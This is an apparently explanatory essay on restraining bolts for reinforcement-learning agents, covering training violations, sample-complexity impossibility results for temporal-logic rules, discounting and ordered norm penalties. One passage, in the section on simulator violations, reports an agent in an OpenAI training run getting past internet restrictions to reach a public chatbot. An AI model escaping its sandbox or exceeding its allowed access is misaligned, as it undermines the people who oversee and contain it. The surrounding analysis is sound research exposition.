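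These times are short for unoptimised, single-threaded Python code. They are good evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn quite intricate rules from an automaton state and a reward, without access to the facts that the rules are about.

### What the scores leave out

Every score comes from runs with exploration switched off, so no one can read the number of training violations from the scores.

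The researchers also plot the average reward during training, but readers cannot work out the number of violations from that either. In the cliff task, each fall subtracts 100 points, so readers can estimate the number of falls from the reward. In the 2019 experiments, a violation has no separate penalty and only causes the agent to miss reward. An agent that ran out of actions without breaking a rule would miss the same reward.

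A rough calculation for Sapientino suggests how large the missing number could be. De Giacomo and colleagues print the part of the formula that covers the first colour, and under it a bip on any wrong cell is a violation that the robot cannot repair. With five actions (four moves and the bip) and ε = 0.2, the agent makes a stray bip on 4% of its steps. Suppose that it has already learned a perfect policy for the 14 visits, that it needs three moves to get to each one, and that stray bips are equally fatal for all the colours. Its chance of completing the 42 moves without one is

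0.96⁴² ≈ 0.18

It would therefore fail in about four out of five training episodes but still score a full 14 with exploration switched off. The actual proportion depends on details such as the distance between cells, but would not affect the score.

The plotted score also belongs to the best policy found so far, so the curve cannot fall. If an agent learned to keep the rule, lost the ability after some unlucky updates and regained it later, the curve would stay flat throughout. A partial score is also ambiguous, because an agent that clears three columns may have broken the rule at the fourth or run out of time.

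The experiments also do not give a success rate. De Giacomo and colleagues chose each time limit so that the agent always finds a policy consistent with the rule. This is a reasonable way to demonstrate a new method, and it shows roughly how long the learning takes. But because the time limits were chosen to be long enough, a designer with a fixed training budget cannot infer from the results how often the agent would fail to find such a policy.

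Only the bolt in the Minecraft-like game is a plain prohibition. It forbids the agent to fetch or use anything unless the agent is next to a resource or a tool. The score for this game counts completed tasks, not forbidden actions, even for the finished policies.

### "Enough training" and the disclaimer

De Giacomo and colleagues write, when describing their implementation, that a sufficiently trained policy will generally satisfy the bolt's rules when it runs in the real world. In their conclusion, however, they say they do not guarantee that the agent will follow the rules during training, and add that "we do not guarantee the hard satisfaction of constraints even after training". They contrast this with shielding, which aims for a hard guarantee.

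The two passages are compatible because they cover different sets of rules. The remark about enough training is an expectation about typical cases, and the rules in the experiments are favourable ones. Clearing columns in order or visiting colours in sequence does little except take the agent longer, and serving the right drink to each guest does not stop the robot from making deliveries. The disclaimer has to hold for every possible bolt, including those with impossible rules or with rewards too small to matter. Neither passage contains any assurance about what the agent does before it has finished learning.

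The earlier passage also doesn't specify how many steps are "enough" or how to test for it. A designer who sees a violation after a long run can therefore always assume that training was too short, even when the real problem is that the bolt's reward is too small.

A designer can verify a particular policy, but this takes work that the bolt was meant to avoid. De Giacomo and colleagues explain that someone would first have to model how the agent's actions affect the bolt's propositions, which means linking the agent's features to the bolt's. The designer could then use model checking, an automatic search through the possible runs of a system for one that breaks a specification. Learning with the bolt requires no such link, which makes the bolt convenient but leaves the designer without a proof of compliance.

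A policy can be checked with less work in a small simulator. If every episode starts in the same situation and every action has a fixed result, a deterministic policy always produces the same run, so watching it once shows whether the policy keeps the rule in that simulator. If starting positions or results vary, a single run is only one sample.

The 2020 version restates the theorem and keeps the phrase "as much as possible" to describe how far the agent will conform. It omits the remark about enough training and the disclaimers, so a reader who knows only this version could mistake the theorem for a promise of compliance.

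### Violations in a simulator

The training violations in the 2019 experiments did not matter, however many there were, because the agents learned in a simulator, where serving wine to a minor harms no one. Extending this conclusion to agents that will later work among people requires some assumptions. The main one, which De Giacomo and colleagues state, is that the simulator must model every development in the world that is relevant to the task and the rule, and its virtual sensors must correspond to the real ones.

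In the cocktail party experiment, the simulator has a known map, with the guests seated at tables in fixed positions. The robot cannot see anyone's age, but the fixed seating lets it learn which table must not get alcohol. If an adult and a minor swapped seats at a real party, a policy that was faultless in the simulator would break the rule by taking the wine to the same table as before, where the minor now sits.

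Letting the robot keep learning at real parties could correct such errors, but the violations would then involve real guests. If ε stayed at 0.2, the robot would choose an action at random on one step in five. Even without exploration, it would have to serve the wrong guest at least once to learn from the mistake. Freezing the policy avoids these violations but preserves every error learned in the simulator. A designer with a poor simulator therefore has the most reason to continue training after deployment, but can then no longer argue that training violations are harmless.

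The defence also requires that nothing the agent does during training can affect the outside world. This is hardly a concern in the 2019 games, where an action moves a paddle on a screen or a robot on a simulated grid. It is a concern when an agent learns to operate computers, because its training environment is itself a computer system and may have connections that its designers have not fully closed. In September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company resumed training its most advanced models only after it had blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

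## A rare harmful transition: why finite training cannot settle some rules

On the cliff grid, a fatal move is fatal every time, so one fall is enough to identify it. Many real hazards cause harm only some of the time. A delivery robot may take a wet corner a thousand times before it slips, and until then nothing in its experience distinguishes that corner from a dry one.

### Two levers

An agent pulls one of two levers at every step. Lever A does nothing. Each pull of lever B has a probability p of causing an event b, which the rule □¬b forbids, and otherwise does nothing. Neither lever earns task reward, and the agent does not know which lever is dangerous or how large p is.

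The chance that n pulls of B are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, 1,000 pulls are all harmless 37% of the time. The agent has to pull B 2,995 times to have a 95% chance of seeing b at least once, or about 6,000 pulls in all if it divides them evenly between the levers.

An agent that always pulls A never breaks the rule. If an agent always pulls B, its chance of staying harmless shrinks to zero as n grows, so it is certain to break the rule eventually, however small p is.

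| p | Chance that 1,000 pulls of B are all harmless | Pulls of B for a 95% chance of seeing b | Chance of a violation in 100 pulls | Chance of a violation in an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 299 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 37% | 2,995 | 9.5% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 29,956 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 2,995,731 | 0.01% | 100% |

No amount of training is large enough for every p. Suppose a designer allows ten million pulls of each lever. If p is one in a billion, there is a 99% chance that all of them are harmless, and the agent can then do no better than guess. If it guesses wrong and pulls B from then on, it will eventually break the rule. A larger penalty would not help, because the agent has never received it. Endless exploration would eventually reveal the harm, but the designer could never be sure that the agent had explored for long enough.

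After n harmless pulls, one can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. This bound doesn't help if the agent will run forever, since any p above zero eventually leads to a violation, but it is useful when runs have a fixed length.

### Which rules a finite sample can settle

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that almost every temporal rule written in LTL has the same problem as the levers. LTLf is based on LTL and has the same operators, but LTL describes infinite sequences.

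A rule is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a single algorithm meets this standard in every environment. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and may not depend on the transition probabilities.

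Yang and colleagues show that a rule is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether it satisfies the rule. "No b at this step or the next" is finitary. □¬b is not, because although a single b breaks the rule, a run without b for H steps can still break it on the next one. ◇a is not finitary either, because although reaching a satisfies the rule, a run that has not yet reached a may still do so. If runs can go on forever, the rule against the cliff, the merchant's rule and the colour sequences in Sapientino are therefore not PAC-learnable.

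The proof begins with two environments that resemble the levers. In both, the agent starts in a state g and usually stays there whatever it does. One action moves it to a state h with probability p, and the other moves it to a state q with the same probability. The environments differ only in which action leads to h and which to q. The agent's goal is to reach h, but the rule "never reach q" would cause the same difficulty.

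As long as the agent has not left g, its data look the same in both environments. In at least one of them, the algorithm's chance of producing a nearly optimal policy from such data is therefore no better than one half. The chance that N samples all leave the agent in g is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the algorithm fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be no more than δ,

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

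With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the agent needs at least 2,302 samples. This is fewer than the 2,995 above because an agent that has not seen the transition still guesses right half the time. The bound grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every p.

To extend this to other rules, Yang and colleagues look for a run that repeats the same stretch forever, where some continuation could still reverse the verdict after any number of repetitions. For □¬b, the repeated stretch is a step without b, and the reversing continuation is b. They prove that every non-finitary rule has such a run. They then attach propositions to g, h and q that make satisfying the rule equivalent to reaching h, so the same bound applies. The bound holds even for an algorithm that can sample any action in any state at will, so it does not depend on the dangerous state being hard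 to reach.

For finitary rules, they turn the rule into a reward over a fixed number of steps and apply an existing algorithm with a known sample bound.

They also measured how many samples several published learning algorithms needed to produce a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time as p was lowered from 0.1 to 0.001. The number rose steeply as p fell. By the formula above, the minimum is 16 samples at p = 0.1 and 1,609 at p = 0.001.

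In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for rules of the form "never b". Their argument also covers algorithms that never stop learning and only have to limit how many bad policies they produce.

Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with 90% probability, to produce at most 1,000 bad policies in its successive policies. Let p be 0.00005, so that the first 2,001 pulls are all harmless about 90% of the time. Compare a world where A is the safe lever with a world where B is. In either world, there is at least an 80% probability that these pulls are all harmless and at least 1,001 of the first 2,001 policies are good. But if the pulls are all harmless, the algorithm receives the same data in both worlds and produces the same policies. No policy is good in both worlds, because an endless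 run includes infinitely many pulls of at least one lever. The 2,001 policies therefore cannot include 1,001 that are good in one world and 1,001 that are good in the other. The guarantee would require two mutually exclusive outcomes to each have a probability of at least 80%, which is impossible.

### Why discounted reward does not solve the problem

An agent with a restraining bolt maximises discounted reward, not the probability of satisfying a rule. Yang and colleagues list the 2019 bolt among objectives that merely resemble LTL, and they leave open whether such objectives are learnable. PAC algorithms exist for ordinary discounted rewards, so an agent with a bolt can have a finite-sample guarantee about its reward, but what that guarantee implies about the rule is a separate question.

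It may imply very little, because discounting can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose the merchant can choose between two endless roads. Road C has a 10% risk of a violation on the first step and none after that. Road D has a 0.1% risk on every step. C is clearly the better choice for keeping the rule, since the merchant is certain to break it eventually on D. With γ = 0.9 and a single penalty of r for the first violation, C costs 0.1r on average. D costs

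0.001r / (1 − 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0099r

The merchant therefore prefers D, whatever the size of the penalty. C is better only if γ is above about 0.991. If the risk on D were 0.01% per step, γ would have to be above about 0.9991. To choose a suitable discount factor, the designer would need to know the risk that the agent is supposed to learn.

Alur and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. For any rewards and discount factor fixed in advance, there are environments where an agent with the highest return does not have the highest chance of satisfying the rule. This is true even if the rewards can depend on the whole history, so a more elaborate automaton would not help. Some published methods translate LTL into rewards correctly when the discount factor is "large enough", but the required value depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

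They also consider constructions that change the agent's problem, such as the product with an automaton. For "never b", they show that no step-by-step construction of this kind can ensure that a policy close enough to optimal in discounted reward is also close to optimal for the rule. A small change in the environment can affect the two objectives very differently. If the risk of lever B rises from zero to one in a billion, the discounted return from always pulling it hardly changes, but the chance of keeping the rule forever falls from 1 to 0.

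Replacing discounted reward with average reward per step does not solve the problem. Alur and colleagues show that average reward can express "never b" exactly, but it is just as sensitive to tiny probabilities, and no PAC algorithm exists for it.

### What a fixed episode length restores

An LTLf rule describes a finite run. If every episode ends within H steps, we always know by step H whether the run satisfied the rule, so the rule is finitary and a finite-sample guarantee is possible again.

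A fixed episode length helps because the agent can ignore hazards that are too rare to matter within one episode. With episodes of 100 steps and p at one in a million, lever B causes a violation in only one episode in 10,000. Suppose the designer will tolerate a 5% chance of a violation per episode. If the agent pulls only B for 59 episodes without a violation, the designer can be 95% confident, without knowing p, that B is within the tolerance, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

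Longer episodes need more training. The 59 episodes amount to 5,900 steps if H is 100 and 59,000 if H is 1,000. The cost can rise much faster in environments with many states. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal and nearly safe policy for episodes of fixed length. For small ε, the main term in their bound on the number of training episodes is proportional to

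H⁴SA / ε²

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Doubling the episode length multiplies this term by 16.

A time limit also enlarges the product state, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain. A merchant who reaches the fork with five steps left can still get to the market by the three-step road through danger, but not by the seven-step road around it. The agent therefore needs a step counter in its state, which increases the small map's 75 product states to 7,500 for episodes of 100 steps.

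The guarantee is also weaker than the original rule. It covers only the first H steps, so a merchant who is one step from the bandits after step H has not violated it. Small risks also add up over many episodes. At p = 0.0005, lever B meets the 5% tolerance but causes a violation in about 49 of every 1,000 episodes. If the designer wants no more than a 1% chance of any violation in 1,000 episodes, those episodes must be treated as one long episode. Reaching the same confidence then requires 299 of these long episodes without a violation, or 299,000 ordinary episodes.

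### From near-optimal reward to a limit on violations

A PAC guarantee for an agent with a bolt limits how far the agent's return can fall below the optimum, and from this we can calculate a limit on violations.

For a policy π, let T(π) be the expected discounted task reward and V(π) the expected discounted number of violations, in which later violations count for less. If the agent pays a penalty r for each violation, its return is T(π) − rV(π). Let π₀ be a policy to compare it with, such as one that never breaks the rule. If π is within e of the optimal return, it cannot be more than e below π₀:

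T(π) − rV(π) ≥ T(π₀) − rV(π₀) − e

Rearranging gives

V(π) − V(π₀) ≤ (e + T(π) − T(π₀)) / r ≤ (e + G) / r

where G is the most task reward that any policy can gain over π₀. The term e/r allows for imperfect learning, and G/r for the temptation to break the rule. The calculation assumes that the detector reports every violation.

At the merchant's fork, the task reward is 53.1 on the lawful road and 81 on the road through danger, so G is about 27.9. In the table, e = 1.

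| Penalty r | Bound (e + G)/r | Most trips that can actually break the rule | Trials needed, worst case | Trials needed if none causes a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.96 | 47% | 1,660 | 90 |
| 300 | 0.096 | 0.37% | 166,000 | 900 |
| 3,000 | 0.0096 | 0.034% | 16.6 million | 9,000 |

With a penalty of 30, the bound is almost useless because it allows nearly one violation per trip. The third column is exact for a merchant who chooses between the two roads at random. Each unlawful trip lowers that merchant's return by r − 27.9, so with e = 1 the share of unlawful trips is at most 1/(r − 27.9). The general bound is looser because it includes the whole of G even for a policy that rarely breaks the rule.

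The last two columns show why a designer cannot just choose an enormous penalty. If the agent's estimate of the chance of a violation is off by α, its estimate of the return is off by rα. To keep the error in the return below e, the agent has to estimate the chance to within e/r. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, ln(2/δ) r² / (2e²) trials are always enough, and the table uses δ = 0.05. If no violation occurs in the sample, about 3r/e trials are enough, by the same reasoning as for the levers. A penalty ten times as large therefore requires between ten and a hundred times as much experience to keep the error below the same e.

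If the amount of experience is fixed instead, the error e grows roughly in proportion to r. The part of the bound that comes from imperfect learning, e/r, then stays about the same as the penalty grows, and only G/r shrinks. A larger penalty removes the incentive to break the rule without helping the agent learn which actions break it.

The agent gains nothing by pulling lever B, so G is zero there. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.001, pulling B at every step produces 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01 discounted violations. At a penalty of 30, this lowers the return by 0.3, so an agent guaranteed to come within 0.3 of the optimum could still pull B forever. The bound e/r is also 0.3/30 = 0.01, which here corresponds to an average of one violation in every 1,000 steps for as long as the agent runs.

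### Guarantees that assume something about the environment

The impossibility results for endless runs apply to algorithms that must work in every environment, so a designer who can rule out some environments may still get a guarantee. Suppose the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. After 2,995 harmless pulls of a lever, the agent can then be 95% confident that the lever is safe, because any harm would have at least that probability on each pull. If the assumption is wrong and p is really 0.0001, lever B still passes this test 74% of the time.

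*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes instead that the designer knows how quickly runs settle into their long-term behaviour. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually enters a set of states, never leaves it, and keeps revisiting every state in it. The ε-recurrence time T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in such a set twice. In an environment with a choice of actions, T is the longest such time over all policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

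For lever B, the set contains only the state *broken*, which the automaton never leaves. With p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000. T grows as the harm becomes rarer, so a designer who knows T also knows roughly how rare the harm can be.

Their algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each product state. Until it has k samples of an action, it assumes that the action leads to certain success, which encourages the agent to try it. It computes the best policy under these assumptions, runs it for T steps, updates the counts and repeats. It stops when the agent has k samples of every action in all the states that the policy can reach within T steps. With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the best possible chance of satisfying the rule, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps on which the current policy is more than 9ε from the best is, up to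 logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

S³AT³ / ε⁴

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This is polynomial, but the actual numbers are very large. Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid with 12 product states, four actions and T = 19, where the agent had to keep visiting two cells without falling into a trap. They set ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, so the guarantee only places the final policy within 0.3 of the best possible chance. Even so, their formula gives a k of about 71 million samples for each of the 48 pairs of state and action. The program took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed with this setting was optimal, and they suggest that k may be needlessly large in practice.

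If the designer knows only the smallest transition probability, p_min, the algorithm can use an upper limit on T:

T ≤ 2S log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_minˢ)

This limit is very large because S is an exponent. For 12 states and a p_min of 0.2, it is about 22 billion steps, whereas T in the test grid was 19.

PAC bounds of this kind say little about how well the agent performs on the way to a good policy. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure the whole learning process by its regret. If v* is the best possible chance of satisfying the rule and v_k the chance under the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

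R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K)

They give an algorithm whose regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors. If the regret were 5√K, for example, the average shortfall would be 5 percentage points over 10,000 episodes and half a point over a million. Unlike with a guarantee about the limit, the designer can stop training when the bound on the average shortfall is low enough.

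The method requires knowing p_min and being able to return the agent to the start. It first uses p_min to find which transitions are possible. From these and the automaton, it computes which states allow the agent to satisfy the rule forever and which make this impossible. The agent must then reach a good state while avoiding the bad ones. For each episode, the algorithm estimates a range of plausible transition probabilities from the data, assumes the most favourable values and follows the best policy for them until a deadline. In a grid experiment, it needed fewer episodes to converge than the algorithm of Perez and colleagues.

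An agent can have low regret and still commit many violations. When the agent enters a bad state, the algorithm sends it back to the start within the same episode, so one episode can contain several violations but add at most 1 to the regret. Failures that even the best policy could not avoid add nothing to the regret, so if the best policy fails in 30% of episodes, an agent with zero regret also fails in 30%.

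Unlike a restraining bolt, both algorithms build a model of the environment from their samples and compute policies from that model and the automaton. Attaching a bolt to Q-learning or Sarsa does not give the designer these guarantees.

### Counting every unsafe step

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often limit the expected total cost of an episode. Under such a limit, safe steps can make up for dangerous ones. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 0.1 per step, and a robot takes ten steps, nine with a cost of 0 and one collision with a cost of 1. The average is 0.1, so the episode complies.

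Xiong and colleagues instead count violations step by step. If c(s) is the cost of being in state s and τ is the highest acceptable cost, each step adds c(s) − τ to the total when this is positive, and nothing otherwise. The robot's nine safe steps add nothing, and the collision adds 0.9. For a yes-or-no rule, setting the cost to 1 in forbidden states and 0 elsewhere, with τ = 0, makes the total equal to the number of unsafe steps during training.

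Their algorithm starts by treating every state and action as safe, and corrects this as the agent meets costs and unexpected transitions. Before each episode, it works backwards from the states that it believes to be unsafe and marks any state from which every action might lead to one of them. The agent then chooses only among actions that avoid the marked states as far as the algorithm knows. Over T steps of training (T is no longer a recurrence time here), the total violation is at most of the order of

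√(ST) + S²AH²

up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from noisy measurements of costs that lie close to the limit. Xiong and colleagues show that it is unavoidable in general, because any algorithm that earns close to the best safe reward in every environment must incur violations of the order of √(ST) in some environment. If every unsafe state is clearly above the limit, as with a yes-or-no rule, a constant replaces √(ST) and the total no longer grows with the length of training, apart from logarithmic factors.

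The second term comes from surprises, which occur when the agent first observes a particular combination of state, action, step number and next state. There are at most S²AH surprises, and each can spoil at most the H steps of one episode. For the merchant's 75 product states, four actions and episodes of 100 steps, S²AH² is 225 million, which is too large to be a useful bound for a training run of a few million steps.

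Neither term depends on p, although the number of pulls the agent needs to identify lever B does. Suppose the event b lasts for a single step. Once B has caused it, the algorithm records b as a possible result of B and avoids that lever. The algorithm keeps a separate record for each step of the episode, because it allows the environment to change from step to step, so 100-step episodes could bring up to about 100 violations. A tiny p delays these violations but does not increase their number. The agent may never find out that B is dangerous, but in that case B has not caused any violations during training.

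Like a restraining bolt, the algorithm cannot guarantee zero violations without prior knowledge. Xiong and colleagues must also assume that some policy avoids unsafe states with certainty. This excludes any environment where every action carries a risk, however slight. If one lever caused b with a probability of one in a million and the other with a probability of one in ten, the algorithm would eventually mark the agent's position as unsafe whichever lever it pulled. In marked states it ignores the safety costs and chooses by task reward alone, so the difference in risk would not affect its choice.

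## The travelling merchant: what "minimising violations" means at the optimum

Even an agent that knew everything about the Travelling Merchant game would sometimes have reason to break a rule, because obeying can reduce the merchant's profit and because two rules can conflict. Such an agent would have no reason to break the rule in the cliff walk or with the two levers. Neufeld and colleagues used the game in 2024 to test normative restraining bolts, which penalise violations, and in 2025 to test ordered normative restraining bolts, which also rank the rules by priority.

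The full game is more detailed than the simplified version in the first section. The merchant walks from its home to a market on the other side of the map, and can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks on the way. It earns reward for each resource it collects and each one it unloads at the market, and loses reward for unloading anywhere else. When bandits attack it in the danger zones, it can fight, give up its goods by unloading them, or try to escape, though escape always fails in these experiments. Without rules, the trained merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights its way through the danger zones.

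### Why rewarding compliance leads to stalling

The 2024 paper includes a small example in which a reward for compliance, whatever its size, fails to produce the right behaviour. A merchant earns 50 for collecting a resource and 100 for unloading one at the market, and a rule forbids taking wood. The merchant starts in a danger zone, with a rock and a tree on the road ahead. The bolt adds a reward of r at every step on which the merchant complies.

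Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies. In the first, the merchant fights its way out of the danger zone, collects the ore and delivers it. In the second, it also collects and delivers the wood. In the third, it stays in the danger zone and keeps trying to escape until the game ends the attempt after 15 turns, with a loss of 50. With γ = 0.9, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Discounted task reward | Steps that earn r |
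|---|---|---|
| Deliver ore only | 75.4 | 10 |
| Deliver ore and wood | 143.0 | 9 |
| Stall in the danger zone | −10.3 | 15 |

Delivering only the ore is better than taking the wood if r is above 103.1 and better than stalling if r is below 60.0, so no value of r satisfies both conditions. The stalling merchant collects the reward because a rule against taking wood is satisfied wherever there is no wood to take.

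This calculation assumes that the merchant loses r on only one step for taking the wood. If the automaton stayed in a failure state instead, the merchant would lose r on every later step too, and any r between 22.0 and 60.0 would make the lawful delivery the best of the three. But if the merchant loses nothing for failed escapes before the last one, stalling for a few turns and then delivering the ore is better than delivering at once whenever r is above about 21.6. A reward large enough to deter the merchant from taking wood would therefore make it stall.

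A suitable reward might exist with a different discount factor, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the main task.

Penalising the violation removes the problem. If taking the wood incurs a penalty p and compliance earns no reward, stalling has a return of −10.3 and the lawful delivery has a return of 75.4, whatever the size of p. The lawful delivery is better than taking the wood if p is above 103.1, the same threshold as before, but p no longer has an upper limit.

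### Resetting the automaton

The automaton cannot leave its final state by itself, so it needs a reset after each violation, and the right reset depends on the rule. For a maintenance obligation such as the ore rule from the first section, the automaton returns to its previous state, *bound*, because the merchant still has the ore and the ban still applies. Suppose the merchant, while bound, crosses two danger cells and an empty cell, then reaches the market.

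| After a violation, the automaton | Penalties on this trip |
|---|---|
| stays in *broken* | 4 |
| returns to *free*, its initial state | 1 |
| returns to *bound*, its previous state | 2 |

Only the last option charges the merchant once for each forbidden step.

For a rule with a deadline, such as reaching the market before sundown, the automaton returns to its initial state. If it returned to its previous state, in which the merchant still has to reach the market, it would register a new violation at every step of the night. The automaton also returns to its initial state for rules about a single moment, such as the ban on taking wood. In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues build the resets into the product's transitions. The merchant receives the penalty for the transition that would have led to the final state, and the automaton moves directly to the reset state.

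The 2024 experiments include a case where the reset changes the merchant's behaviour. One rule forbids the merchant from entering danger zones, with a penalty of 5. Another requires it to unload its goods if bandits attack it there, with a penalty of 120. The unloading rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after the agent has broken another rule. The researchers set up the game so that the merchant had to pass through one danger zone. It unloaded its goods there, then avoided a later danger zone even though the route through it had more resources. According to Neufeld and colleagues, without the reset it would also have entered the later zone, because it would have incurred the penalty either way.

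With these resets, the automaton counts violations per step rather than per incident. A merchant that spends one turn unloading in a danger zone and another walking out breaks the danger rule twice, although an observer might call it a single visit.

Permissions also make violations harder to count. In another 2024 experiment, the merchant may take wood if it has none, as an exception to the general ban. The bolt still applies the ban's penalty of 100, but a separate formula for the exception adds 100 back. The merchant takes wood once and receives the same reward as if no rule existed, but a count based only on the ban's automaton would still include a violation.

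### One violation by design

In the 2025 conflict experiment, the merchant's most important rule is to reach the market before sundown, and its less important rule is to stay out of danger zones. Every road to the market crosses a danger zone near home. The merchant can avoid a second one further on by taking a route with fewer resources. If we count each visit to a danger zone as one violation, the merchant has three main options.

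| Policy | Violations of the sundown rule | Violations of the danger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 |
| Cross one danger zone | 0 | 1 |
| Cross both danger zones | 0 | 2 |

No policy keeps both rules. A priority order that puts the sundown rule first keeps only the policies with the fewest violations of that rule, which eliminates staying near home. Among these, it keeps the policies with the fewest violations of the danger rule, which eliminates crossing both zones. The task reward only decides between policies that are still tied.

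After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant crossed the unavoidable danger zone, arrived before sundown and avoided the other zone. With the danger rule alone, it circled near its home until the episode ran out of time. Penalties can therefore also leave the merchant idle, although in this case idling is the only way to obey the rule.

A learning agent maximises a sum of rewards and does not follow a ranking, so the designer has to find penalties that make the ranked policy optimal. The ordered bolt's algorithm looks for the smallest such penalties. For this map, they are 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for being in a danger zone.

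The more important rule has the smaller penalty. If only penalties counted, the merchant should stay near home, where it would incur a single penalty of 15.5 instead of at least 57.5 for the crossing. It crosses because it also earns reward by collecting resources and selling them at the market. The penalty for danger has to outweigh the reward from the extra resources on the route through the avoidable zone, while the penalty for missing the market only has to add to an existing incentive. If market prices fell far enough, the same penalties would keep the merchant at home, breaking its most important rule, until somebody recalculated them.

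The calculation, a form of value iteration, took about two and a half hours on a single processor core. Value iteration uses the environment's transition probabilities, so a designer who can run it already has a model of the environment. The designer could in principle compute the ranked policy from that model without any training, and so avoid training violations.

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues replace the calculation with a search that trains agents under many different penalties and keeps the best. For the merchant, the search found different penalties but the same policy. The search needs no model, but each set of penalties requires a new training run with its own violations.

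They also criticise strict priority orders. If a self-driving car's most important rule is to avoid collisions, and every trip carries a small risk of one, then under a strict order the car should never leave the garage. No improvement on less important rules, or in the task itself, can compensate for even a tiny increase in that risk.

Tulcan (2026), in *Built to Behave*, raises a different objection, that a set of norms may not cover every circumstance in which breaking one is reasonable. An ordered bolt permits a violation only as far as the norms provide for it. Tulcan proposes a version that also permits violations when the human values behind the norms justify them. With such a bolt, a count of violations would be an even poorer measure of how well the agent behaves, because some violations would be correct decisions that the norms did not provide for.

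### What the 2025 theorem guarantees

To say what an agent with several rules should achieve, Neufeld and colleagues define a maximally compliant policy. Let Vᵢ(π, s) be the expected discounted number of violations of rule i when the agent starts in product state s and follows policy π:

Vᵢ(π, s) = E[ v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + … ]

where vₜ is 1 if the agent breaks rule i at step t, and 0 otherwise. A policy is maximally compliant if no other policy has a lower value of Vᵢ for any rule in any product state. (The paper defines it as maximising a reward of −1 per violation, which amounts to the same thing.)

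Theorem 1 states that any maximally compliant policy minimises the discounted count of violations of each rule. The proof is little more than a change of sign, since maximising the negative of a count minimises the count.

Neufeld and colleagues show that a maximally compliant policy exists if every product state has at least one action that is optimal for all the rules at once. No such policy exists if keeping one rule requires breaking another. In the conflict experiment, the merchant has to head for the danger zone to keep the sundown rule and stay away from it to keep the danger rule, so no policy is maximally compliant.

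A priority order solves this, because there is always a policy that is best under that order. Neufeld and colleagues prove this, and they also prove that with suitable penalties every optimal policy is best under that order.

The minimum number of violations can be well above zero, as it is for the merchant. It is also an average, so a policy with a 10% chance of nine violations at the start of a run counts as better than one that always commits a single violation there. The definition of maximal compliance leaves out the task reward, which the agent also optimises, so if the penalties are too small, the agent's optimal policy will not be maximally compliant even when a maximally compliant policy exists. The guarantee, like Theorem 6 of De Giacomo and colleagues, covers only the optimal policy.

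The computed penalties also cover fewer states than the theorem does. When every episode starts in the same place, the program calculates penalties only for that starting state. They make the ranked policy optimal from that state and from every state the merchant can reach by following the policy. If a random exploratory move or a change to the map puts the merchant in any other state, the penalties may no longer be large enough.

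### Early violations and late ones

Because the theorem uses a discounted count, its minimum can differ from the minimum number of violations. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 0 counts as 1. Violations at steps 10 and 11 together count as

0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66

By this measure, a policy with two later violations is better than a policy with one immediate violation. The table adds two more extreme cases and compares two discount factors.

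| Violations | Plain count | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| once, at step 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| at steps 10 and 11 | 2 | 0.66 | 1.80 |
| at every step from 20 to 29 | 10 | 0.79 | 7.82 |
| at every step from 22 onwards, forever | unlimited | 0.98 | 80.2 |

At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, breaking the rule at every step from step 22 onward is slightly better than breaking it once at the start. At γ = 0.99, the order is the same as for the plain count. For the pair of violations at steps 10 and 11, the order changes at about γ = 0.936.

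This preference may make sense for some rules, since a later violation leaves more time for somebody to intervene. But designers usually choose the discount factor for how they want the agent to value its task reward, and it applies to the rules only because the bolt adds everything into one sum.

Discounting also gives the agent an incentive to delay a violation it cannot avoid. Suppose the merchant must enter a danger zone and can reach the market before sundown whether it enters at step 2 or step 6. A violation counts as 0.81 at step 2 and 0.53 at step 6. The priority order also compares discounted counts, so the best policy under it waits near home as long as the deadline allows. Delaying sales does not matter, because task reward ranks below both rules.

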